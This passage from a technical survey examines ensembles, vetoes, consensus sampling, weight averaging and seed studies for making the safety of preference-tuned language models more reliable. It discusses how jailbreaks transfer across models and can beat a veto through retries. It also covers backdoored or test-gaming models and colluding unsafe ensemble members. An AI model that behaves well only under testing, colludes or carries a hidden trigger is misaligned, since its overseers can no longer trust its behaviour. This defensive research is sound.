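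### Failures that the models share

No combination rule helps with a prompt that every model answers. Chang and colleagues found that a prompt that breaks one model at least nine times in ten is just as reliable against a copy with another post-training seed in 75.0% of cases. The share was 60.9% for a model from another pretraining run on the same data and 58.7% for one trained on different data.

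If both models in a two-model veto answer a prompt at least 90% of the time, the pair lets through at least 81% of attempts. With two copies of one base model, at least 61% of attempts with these strong prompts would therefore succeed (0.75 × 0.81). With models from two pretraining runs, at least 49% would. The real figures would be higher, because a second model that answers less than 90% of the time may still answer often.

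For prompts in general, let p_1 and p_2 be the two models' average compliance rates, σ_1 and σ_2 the standard deviations of their rates across prompts, and r the correlation between those rates. If the models sample their answers independently, the chance that both comply is

$$P(\text{both comply}) = p_1p_2 + r\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

The table applies the formula using correlations from Chang and colleagues' models. It assumes that each model complies with 28% of jailbreak attempts on average and, for illustration, that its compliance rate has a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts.

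| Second model in the veto | Correlation | Attack success under the veto |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, sampled again | 1 | 16.8% |
| Another post-training seed | 0.984 | 16.7% |
| Another pretraining run, same data | 0.811 | 15.1% |
| Another pretraining dataset | 0.779 | 14.9% |
| Unrelated weaknesses | 0 | 7.8% |

A second post-training seed adds almost nothing here beyond sampling the same model twice. Most of the drop from 28% comes from sampling randomness, which an attacker can overcome by retrying. If each model answers a prompt half the time, a two-model veto lets through a quarter of attempts, but an attacker who tries ten times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer considering a two-seed veto should therefore compare it with a veto over two samples from one model.

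Shared failures also limit systems that combine different kinds of safeguard. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and attacked each with prompts optimised against it. The overlap between any two safeguards' failures was not clearly greater than the overlap between two independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because it was easier to get the model to answer some harmful requests than others. Having one strong safeguard mattered far more than the number of safeguards. The main attack succeeded in 74% of attempts without safeguards and in 3% with a separate guard model, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference.

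In that experiment, estimates based on separate tests of the safeguards also understated how often attacks on the combined system succeeded, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The experiment combined safeguards around one model rather than several tuned models. But a developer who plans to use a veto has the same reason to test attacks on the whole system, because an attacker can search for a prompt that gets past all its members at once.

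### The cost in over-refusal

A veto refuses a harmless request if any model does. If two models refuse shares q_1 and q_2 of harmless requests, and both refuse a share q_12, the pair refuses

$$q_{\text{veto}} = q_1 + q_2 - q_{12}$$

Suppose each model refuses 10% of requests. The pair then refuses 10% if both models refuse exactly the same requests, and 19% if their refusals are independent, in which case q_12 is 1%. If their refusals are positively correlated, the pair's rate falls between 10% and 19%. With independent refusals, three models would refuse 27% and five would refuse 41%.

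Two experiments with other kinds of veto show how often such systems can refuse harmless prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) used detectors that monitor a language model's internal activity. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, refusals rose from 12.2% with one detector to 20.0% when either of two could trigger a refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from testing them separately.

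Copies of one base model should add fewer needless refusals, because they probably refuse many of the same harmless requests. But their shared behaviour also limits the benefit on jailbreaks. *Beyond the Prompt* replaces the veto with a combined harmfulness score and a threshold, which reduced needless refusals on XSTest. Similarly, a developer could average several models' estimated probabilities of refusal and set the threshold to keep over-refusal under a cap. A fair comparison would use a single model adjusted to the same level of over-refusal.

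### Consensus sampling

A veto depends on a classifier that recognises refusals. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, November 2025) proposes a method that needs neither a classifier nor a definition of harm. It uses the probabilities that the models give to each other's answers. An answer is suspect if only one model gives it a high probability, but if several do, it probably doesn't come from one bad model.

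The developer chooses three numbers:

- k is the number of models.
- s is the number of models assumed to be safe, without knowing which ones they are.
- R is the largest number of attempts for each request.

In each attempt, the method picks one of the k models at random and samples an answer y. It then computes the probability that every model gives to y and sorts these from the smallest, p_(1)(y), to the largest, p_(k)(y). It accepts the answer with probability

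$$\text{accept}(y) = \frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(y)}$$

If it rejects R answers in a row, it abstains. A smaller s makes the rule stricter. With s = k, it accepts every answer, which amounts to picking a model at random.

The method's risk is the chance that it returns an answer in U, a set of unsafe answers. For every prompt and every choice of U, this risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if an adversary controls the other k − s models.

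The chance of abstaining is

$$P(\text{abstain}) = (1-Z)^R, \qquad Z = \sum_y \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)$$

where Z is the chance of accepting an answer in a single attempt. Z is large only if the models give substantial probability to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstention becomes rare as R grows, provided that more than half of the models are safe and that these models overlap.

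In this example, three models respond to a harmful prompt that has only two possible answers, a refusal and a harmful answer. Model 1 gives the harmful answer 2% of the time, model 2 4%, and model 3, the bad one, 90%. With k = 3 and s = 2, the acceptance probabilities are as follows.

| Candidate answer | Probability under models 1, 2 and 3 | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Acceptance probability |
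|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.98, 0.96, 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 78% |
| Harmful answer | 0.02, 0.04, 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 9% |

In one attempt, consensus sampling returns a refusal 53% of the time and the harmful answer 3% of the time, and it rejects the candidate the remaining 44% of the time. With up to five attempts, it abstains 1.6% of the time and returns the harmful answer 5.3% of the time, well below the guaranteed limit of 15%. Picking a model at random would give the harmful answer 32% of the time. Consensus sampling therefore protects against a bad member, but its 5.3% rate is still worse than that of either of the safer models on its own.

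If all three models gave the harmful answer 90% of the time, the method would accept every candidate and give that answer just as often. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to help more against backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models.

A model that behaves well only in tests would resemble one with a backdoor. Suppose each seed has an independent 5% chance of producing such a model. Two or more of three models would then be bad only 0.7% of the time, while keeping the best of three seeds could select a bad model up to 14% of the time. If the behaviour came from the base model or the training data, all three models could have it, and consensus sampling would give no protection.

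The main practical difficulty is that the models' output distributions may overlap too little. Suppose that two models would give nearly the same answer, but the second gives each token on average a 5% lower probability than the first. Over 200 tokens, the second model's probability for the whole answer falls to 0.95^200, or about 0.004%, of the first's, so with k = 2 and s = 1 the method would almost always reject the first model's answer. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. They suggest that the method is better suited to tightly constrained answers, and a simple decision to comply or refuse would be one.

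The consensus sampling paper's test on a generative model used images rather than refusals. Three sources responded to 30 prompts, and one of them hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. The bad source was easy to reject because it gave all its probability to its own images. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

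### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes reliable consensus sampling, which replaces abstention with a fallback. After R rejections, the method keeps up to s of the rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then returns the one with the highest sum of its k − s largest model probabilities. The fallback is meant to keep the system working when bad models deliberately give safe answers a very low probability.

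The fallback adds a term to the risk guarantee:

$$\text{risk} \;\le\; R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

where μ(U) is the average risk of the s safe models and ρ(U) is the chance that the fallback returns an unsafe answer. In the three-model example, this extra risk is large when R is small.

| Attempts (R) | Harmful answers, original method | Abstentions, original method | Harmful answers, reliable version |
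|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 44% | 32% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 19% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 1.6% | 5.5% |

The reliable version returns whatever it sampled when it has only one attempt, so it is then no safer than picking a model at random. The two methods are nearly equal with five attempts. The fallback's final choice also uses the largest probabilities. The original rule leaves these out of its numerator because a bad model can inflate them.

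The paper reports a "safe rate" of 82.9% for the reliable version and 20.4% for the original when fewer than half of the models are unsafe. The safe rate is the share of runs that end with an answer from a safe model, so abstentions count as failures. The original abstained in 71.8% of runs. By subtraction, an unsafe model supplied the answer in 7.8% of runs with the original and 17.1% with the reliable version. When the unsafe models colluded, those shares rose to 15.6% and 32.1%. Avoiding abstention therefore made the system more useful but let through about twice as many answers from unsafe models. The experiment simulated the unsafe models by perturbing the safe models' probabilities and didn't measure whether the answers were harmful.

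For a harmful request, abstaining is as good as refusing. The reliable version makes more sense where a missing answer is a serious problem, for instance when most requests are harmless and the models rarely overlap.

### Diversity and averaging pull in opposite directions

Among models trained on the same data, those from separate pretraining runs provide the most useful diversity, as Eisenstein and colleagues also found for reward models. But averaging the weights of such models usually produces a model that doesn't work. Models from the same pretraining run can be averaged, but they share most of their weaknesses. Consensus sampling has a similar tradeoff, because models that fail differently may also word their answers differently, so their outputs overlap less.

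Separate pretraining runs also take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, each taking about 15,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 processors. A developer could instead combine existing models, although they often split text into tokens differently. Chan and colleagues handle this by converting every model's predictions into probabilities for bytes.

The extra diversity from a second pretraining run doesn't seem to depend on one set of safety data. When Chang and colleagues repeated the tuning with other public safety data, copies of one base model still had more similar weaknesses than models from separate pretraining runs. The difference in correlation was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same base models and seeds tuned on the original data.

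Weight averaging can match or beat an output ensemble when both are possible. Khan and colleagues combined four versions of their small classifier, each trained for a different skill. Averaging the weights kept 52% of the specialists' gains. Six ways of combining the predictions kept between 26% and 54%. Only choosing the most confident model matched the weight average, and it required running four or five models for every decision. Training one model on all the data exceeded the specialists' gains. The models differed in skill rather than only in seed, and the tests didn't involve refusals, but the result is a reason to try weight averaging first, since it takes less compute.

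### Distilling the ensemble into one model

Distillation trains a single student model to imitate the ensemble, so that the finished system runs only one model. For DPO models, the geometric-mean identity supplies a natural target. The developer can take the loss from reward model distillation and replace the reward model's score with the mean of the tuned models' implicit rewards:

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta\big[\Delta_m(x,y_1)-\Delta_m(x,y_2)\big] - \beta\big[\Delta_\theta(x,y_1)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

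Here Δ_m is the log ratio between tuned model m and its reference model, and Δ_θ is the same ratio for the student. If all the models share a reference model, a student with zero loss on every pair of answers would equal the geometric mean of the ensemble. The loss uses only the probabilities of whole answers, so the ensemble members can come from separate pretraining runs and even use different tokenizers. In principle, then, distillation can combine models whose weights a developer can't average.

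In practice, the student matches the ensemble only on prompts like those in its training data. It also starts from one base model and may inherit that model's weaknesses. A student could therefore copy the ensemble's refusals in training and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks that work on its base model. Distilling a veto would also train the student to repeat the veto's needless refusals.

The student's own seed adds variance too. As a hypothetical example, if four tuned models reduce the spread from 2.1 points to 1.05, and the student's seed adds an independent standard deviation of 1 point, the final spread is √(1.05² + 1²), or about 1.45 points. To find the real spread, a developer would have to distil the same ensemble several times with different seeds and compare the students' attack success rates and over-refusal.

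## What the fixes cost and how to test them

Distilling an output ensemble adds one training run but saves computation on every later answer. The other fixes also differ in when they use computation. The table compares the fixes for k seeds or k reward models, and its last column gives the computation per answer as a multiple of what one model uses.

| Fix | Training runs | Safety tests | Models in memory when answering | Cost per answer |
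|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seed selection | k | k, plus 1 audit | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging within one run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soup | k | 1 (k more to screen the ingredients) | 1 | 1 |
| Reward model ensemble | k reward models, 1 language model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output ensemble | k | 1, on the whole system | k | 1 to k, or more |

Averaging checkpoints within a run takes almost no extra computation, but it does not remove the lasting shift caused by the seed. A reward model ensemble adds substantial computation during reinforcement learning, because all k models must score every sampled answer. The resources needed for an output ensemble depend on how it uses its models. Picking one model at random for each request takes no more computation than using a single model, although all k must stay loaded. Averaging token probabilities requires running all k models for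 every token. Consensus sampling can generate several candidate answers, and every model must score each one.

Preference tuning can take little compute. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed ordinary DPO on about 27,000 preference pairs. Training took 21.6 minutes for Llama-3.2-3B on one Nvidia H200 processor and 46.6 minutes for Llama-3-8B on two H100s, so five seeds of the larger model would need about 8 GPU-hours. Safety tests can add a lot of compute. Collecting 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, as Chang and colleagues did, produces up to 33 million tokens per model, and seed selection has to test every candidate.

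### Measuring the noise floor first

Researchers can't tell whether a fix has reduced the spread between seeds unless they know what the spread was before. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (August 2026) describe what happened when they measured it late. They had fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new training datasets to improve its accuracy. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. This 7.7-point range, which they call the noise floor, was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

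Three runs are enough to show that the noise is large, but too few to measure it precisely. Their standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. With ten runs, the interval would extend from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

The paper also gives a standard formula for the number of seeds n that each of two methods needs if researchers want a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% level:

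$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed 11 seeds per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Detecting a 3-point difference in attack success rate would also take 11 seeds per method, given the 2.1-point spread between small preference-tuned models.

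Each measure needs its own noise floor. Across the same three seeds, the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, while the median length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A developer therefore can't assume that over-refusal varies as much as attack success. The study measured accuracy after supervised fine-tuning, so its 4.4-point figure can't be used as an estimate for safety.

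A seed study can also go wrong because the software ignores the seed. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that DPO scored exactly 51.18% on a mathematics test with each of three seeds, because the software had shuffled the examples the same way each time. After Li fixed this, three DPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. Comparing the training losses of runs with two different seeds is a quick check for this bug.

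Noise in the test can instead make runs look more different than they are. In an extreme case, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports refusal rates of 20% and 40% for two runs of one configuration, but with ten prompts they differ by only two answers. *SHARD* (2026) resampled one trained model's answers five times because retraining was too expensive, and acknowledges that this is no substitute for training with several seeds.

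### Testing whether the spread has fallen

Testing whether soups reduce variance requires several soups made from disjoint sets of seeds, because soups that share ingredients tend to resemble each other. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged four runs of a model that ranks search results into one soup. The soup scored 0.547 on one collection of tests, while the four runs averaged 0.544 with a standard deviation of 0.001. That suggests a small improvement in quality, but one score isn't enough to estimate how much soups vary.

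The usual test statistic is the ratio of the two sample variances:

$$F = \frac{s^2_{\text{single}}}{s^2_{\text{soup}}}$$

If averaging has no effect on the variance and the scores are normally distributed, this ratio follows an F distribution. With ten single runs and ten soups, it exceeds 3.18 only 5% of the time, so a researcher could treat a higher value as evidence of a smaller spread. If soups of four really cut the variance fourfold, the chance of passing that threshold is

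$$P\!\left(F_{9,9} > \frac{3.18}{4}\right) \approx 63\%$$

This design takes 50 training runs, ten for the single models and forty for the soups. Even then, it would miss a real fourfold reduction in variance more than a third of the time.

The ten separate single runs are unnecessary, though, because the forty ingredients are also single runs. The differences within each group of four give three degrees of freedom for estimating the single-run variance, so ten groups give thirty. If scores are normally distributed, these differences are independent of the group means. They are also independent of the soups' scores if each soup's score behaves like the mean of its ingredients' scores. Using the ingredients lowers the threshold to 2.86 and raises the chance of detection to 77%, with ten fewer runs.

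| Soups of four | Runs, with as many separate single runs | Chance of detection | Runs, reusing the ingredients | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 33% | 20 | 38% |
| 10 | 50 | 63% | 40 | 77% |
| 15 | 75 | 81% | 60 | 93% |
| 20 | 100 | 90% | 80 | 98% |

These figures assume that the safety test is almost noiseless. In the earlier example, using one answer to each of 200 shared prompts would add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. This noise would inflate both variances, reducing the expected ratio from 4 to about 1.5 and the 50-run design's chance of success to 15%. Adding prompts and answers per prompt therefore matters as much here as adding seeds.

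The F test also relies heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. In the Greek study, two runs scored about 76 and one fell to 68.7, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. A Brown–Forsythe test, which compares average distances from each group's median, is less sensitive to such outliers. Researchers shouldn't drop the failed runs, because preventing them may be the main reason for using a fix.

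Seed selection is easier to test because it mainly changes the average. A researcher can train groups of five seeds, choose the safest run in each, and measure how far its attack success rate on the audit set falls below the group's mean. With a true spread of 2.1 points and perfect selection, the expected gain is 2.4 points, with a standard deviation of only about 1.0 between groups. Five groups, or 25 runs, would measure the gain with a standard error of about 0.5. Detecting the smaller spread between selected runs is much harder. Five-seed selection cuts the variance by a factor of at most 2.2, and comparing ten selected runs with ten single runs would detect that reduction only about 30% of the time.

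A researcher could compare most of the fixes directly with one set of forty runs. For each group of four seeds, they would keep the safest, average all four into a soup, combine their outputs, and separately average the late checkpoints of one run. They would then test every result on the same audit set. Reward model ensembles would need extra runs, with separate reward models for each group. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured, forty DPO runs would take about 14 GPU-hours for the 3-billion-parameter model or 62 for the 8-billion-parameter one, not counting testing.

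Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study comparing how much safety varies between seeds under each of these fixes. The searches did not cover forums or the wider web, so a comparison could exist elsewhere. The closest result is in *Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025), which compared groups of models with and without weight averaging. Scores on different categories of the same benchmark were more strongly correlated across the averaged models. But this measures consistency between categories, not the spread of scores between models, and the benchmarks tested skills such as calling software tools rather than safety.

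### Making training itself steadier

A developer could instead change the training method so that the seed matters less. CompassDPO is a recent attempt to stabilise DPO. Let s be a pair's margin, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. It is positive when the model favours the preferred answer more than the reference model does. Each pair pushes its margin up with strength σ(−s), which is 7.4 times as large at s = −2 as at s = +2. Late in training, a few pairs that the model still gets wrong, some of them mislabelled, can therefore dominate an update.

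The method limits their influence in two ways. After the first 30% of training, it selects a few pairs that the model ranks against their labels and mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

$$\tilde\ell = -(1-w)\log\sigma(s) - w\log\sigma(-s)$$

The push towards the recorded label then falls from σ(−s) to σ(−s) − w. For a pair with s = −2, a weight of w = 0.5 reduces it from 0.88 to 0.38. The method also lowers the highest 30% of losses in each batch partway to a threshold. Neither step noticeably lengthens training.

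Liu and colleagues trained four models on a safety dataset with this method, with ordinary DPO, and with Dr.DPO, an earlier variant designed to tolerate bad labels. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, over four other safety benchmarks and two judges.

| Model | DPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.21 | 11.35 | 7.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.58 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
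| Llama-3-8B | 22.85 | 2.09 | 1.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.39 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

The improvements over DPO are much larger than a seed effect of about two points. The advantage over Dr.DPO is under half a point on three of the models, so another seed might reverse it. Over-refusal on Llama-3.2-3B was higher than with DPO, though lower than with Dr.DPO, so some of the gain over DPO may come from refusing more.

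Liu and colleagues did not report how much safety varies across seeds. They repeated training five times to measure how long it takes, and the only spread they report for those runs is in training time, at 8 to 15 seconds. The "stability" they describe refers to updates within a run.

The method could lower or raise seed variance. Capping the influence of individual pairs might make their order matter less. But the correction relies on the ranking the model has formed by 30% of the way through training, so it could also reinforce early differences between seeds. In one of the paper's experiments, deliberately flipped labels did more harm when they all came in that early phase than when they were spread throughout training, so the order of the examples still matters, at least in extreme cases.

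Other results, none of which concern refusals, suggest that the training method can considerably change the spread between seeds. IPO, a relative of DPO, aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of rewarding ever larger gaps. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), four DPO runs of Qwen3-8B ended with gaps between 152 and 2,219, while four IPO runs ended between 4.9 and 7.1. Li also found a smaller spread for IPO on mathematics, 0.22 points against 0.61 for DPO, but with only three seeds each. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examined models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Adding a DPO stage before GRPO cut the spread between seeds on one measure of values from 0.064 to 0.033 in one model and to 0.037 in another, although the effect depended on the model and the measure.

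Testing a steadier training method takes fewer runs than testing a soup because each replicate is one run. Comparing ten runs of the new method with ten of the old gives a 63% chance of detecting a fourfold reduction in variance, the same as the 50-run design for soups. A developer can also make a soup from several runs of the steadier method.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is a table with every seed's attack success rate and over-refusal, as in *DACE*, because results from a single seed can rank methods wrongly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two methods for keeping a released model safe when someone later fine-tunes it on harmful data. With the first seed, RepNoise had a harmfulness score of 15.7 and BECON 27.5 (lower is safer). With two more seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed near 24.6. The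 researchers repeated the comparison because RepNoise had looked better at first, which probably exaggerates the reversal.

Reported results should include the worst run and the number of seeds alongside the mean. The worst run is likely to be worse when developers train more seeds, so a recipe can look riskier just because they tested it more thoroughly.

*SafeEvo* (2026) gives a good example of using the worst run in a comparison. It trained only the parts of a model that it had linked to safety, and compared the results with training random parts of the same size. The worst of four seeds had an attack success rate of 8.81%, lower than the 11.32% of the best of 18 random controls. If the choice of parts made no difference, all four seeds would beat all 18 controls only once in 7,315 experiments on average.

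Statistical tests should treat trained models, not prompts, as independent observations. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) follows this rule in a small DPO experiment, where the differences between two methods across three seeds were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. Testing on thousands of prompts would measure each difference more precisely, but there would still be only three independent observations. The paper also recommends using a power calculation to choose the number of seeds and deciding in advance the smallest effect that would matter.

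A report on a fix should state what the seed controlled, which judge labelled the answers, how many prompts and answers each score covers, and whether the developer chose the selection rule before seeing the results. For a selected seed or a greedy soup, the main result should be the audit score, because the selection score is inflated. Publishing the judge's label for every prompt, as Chang and colleagues did, lets others recompute the spread and check whether the seeds fail on the same prompts.
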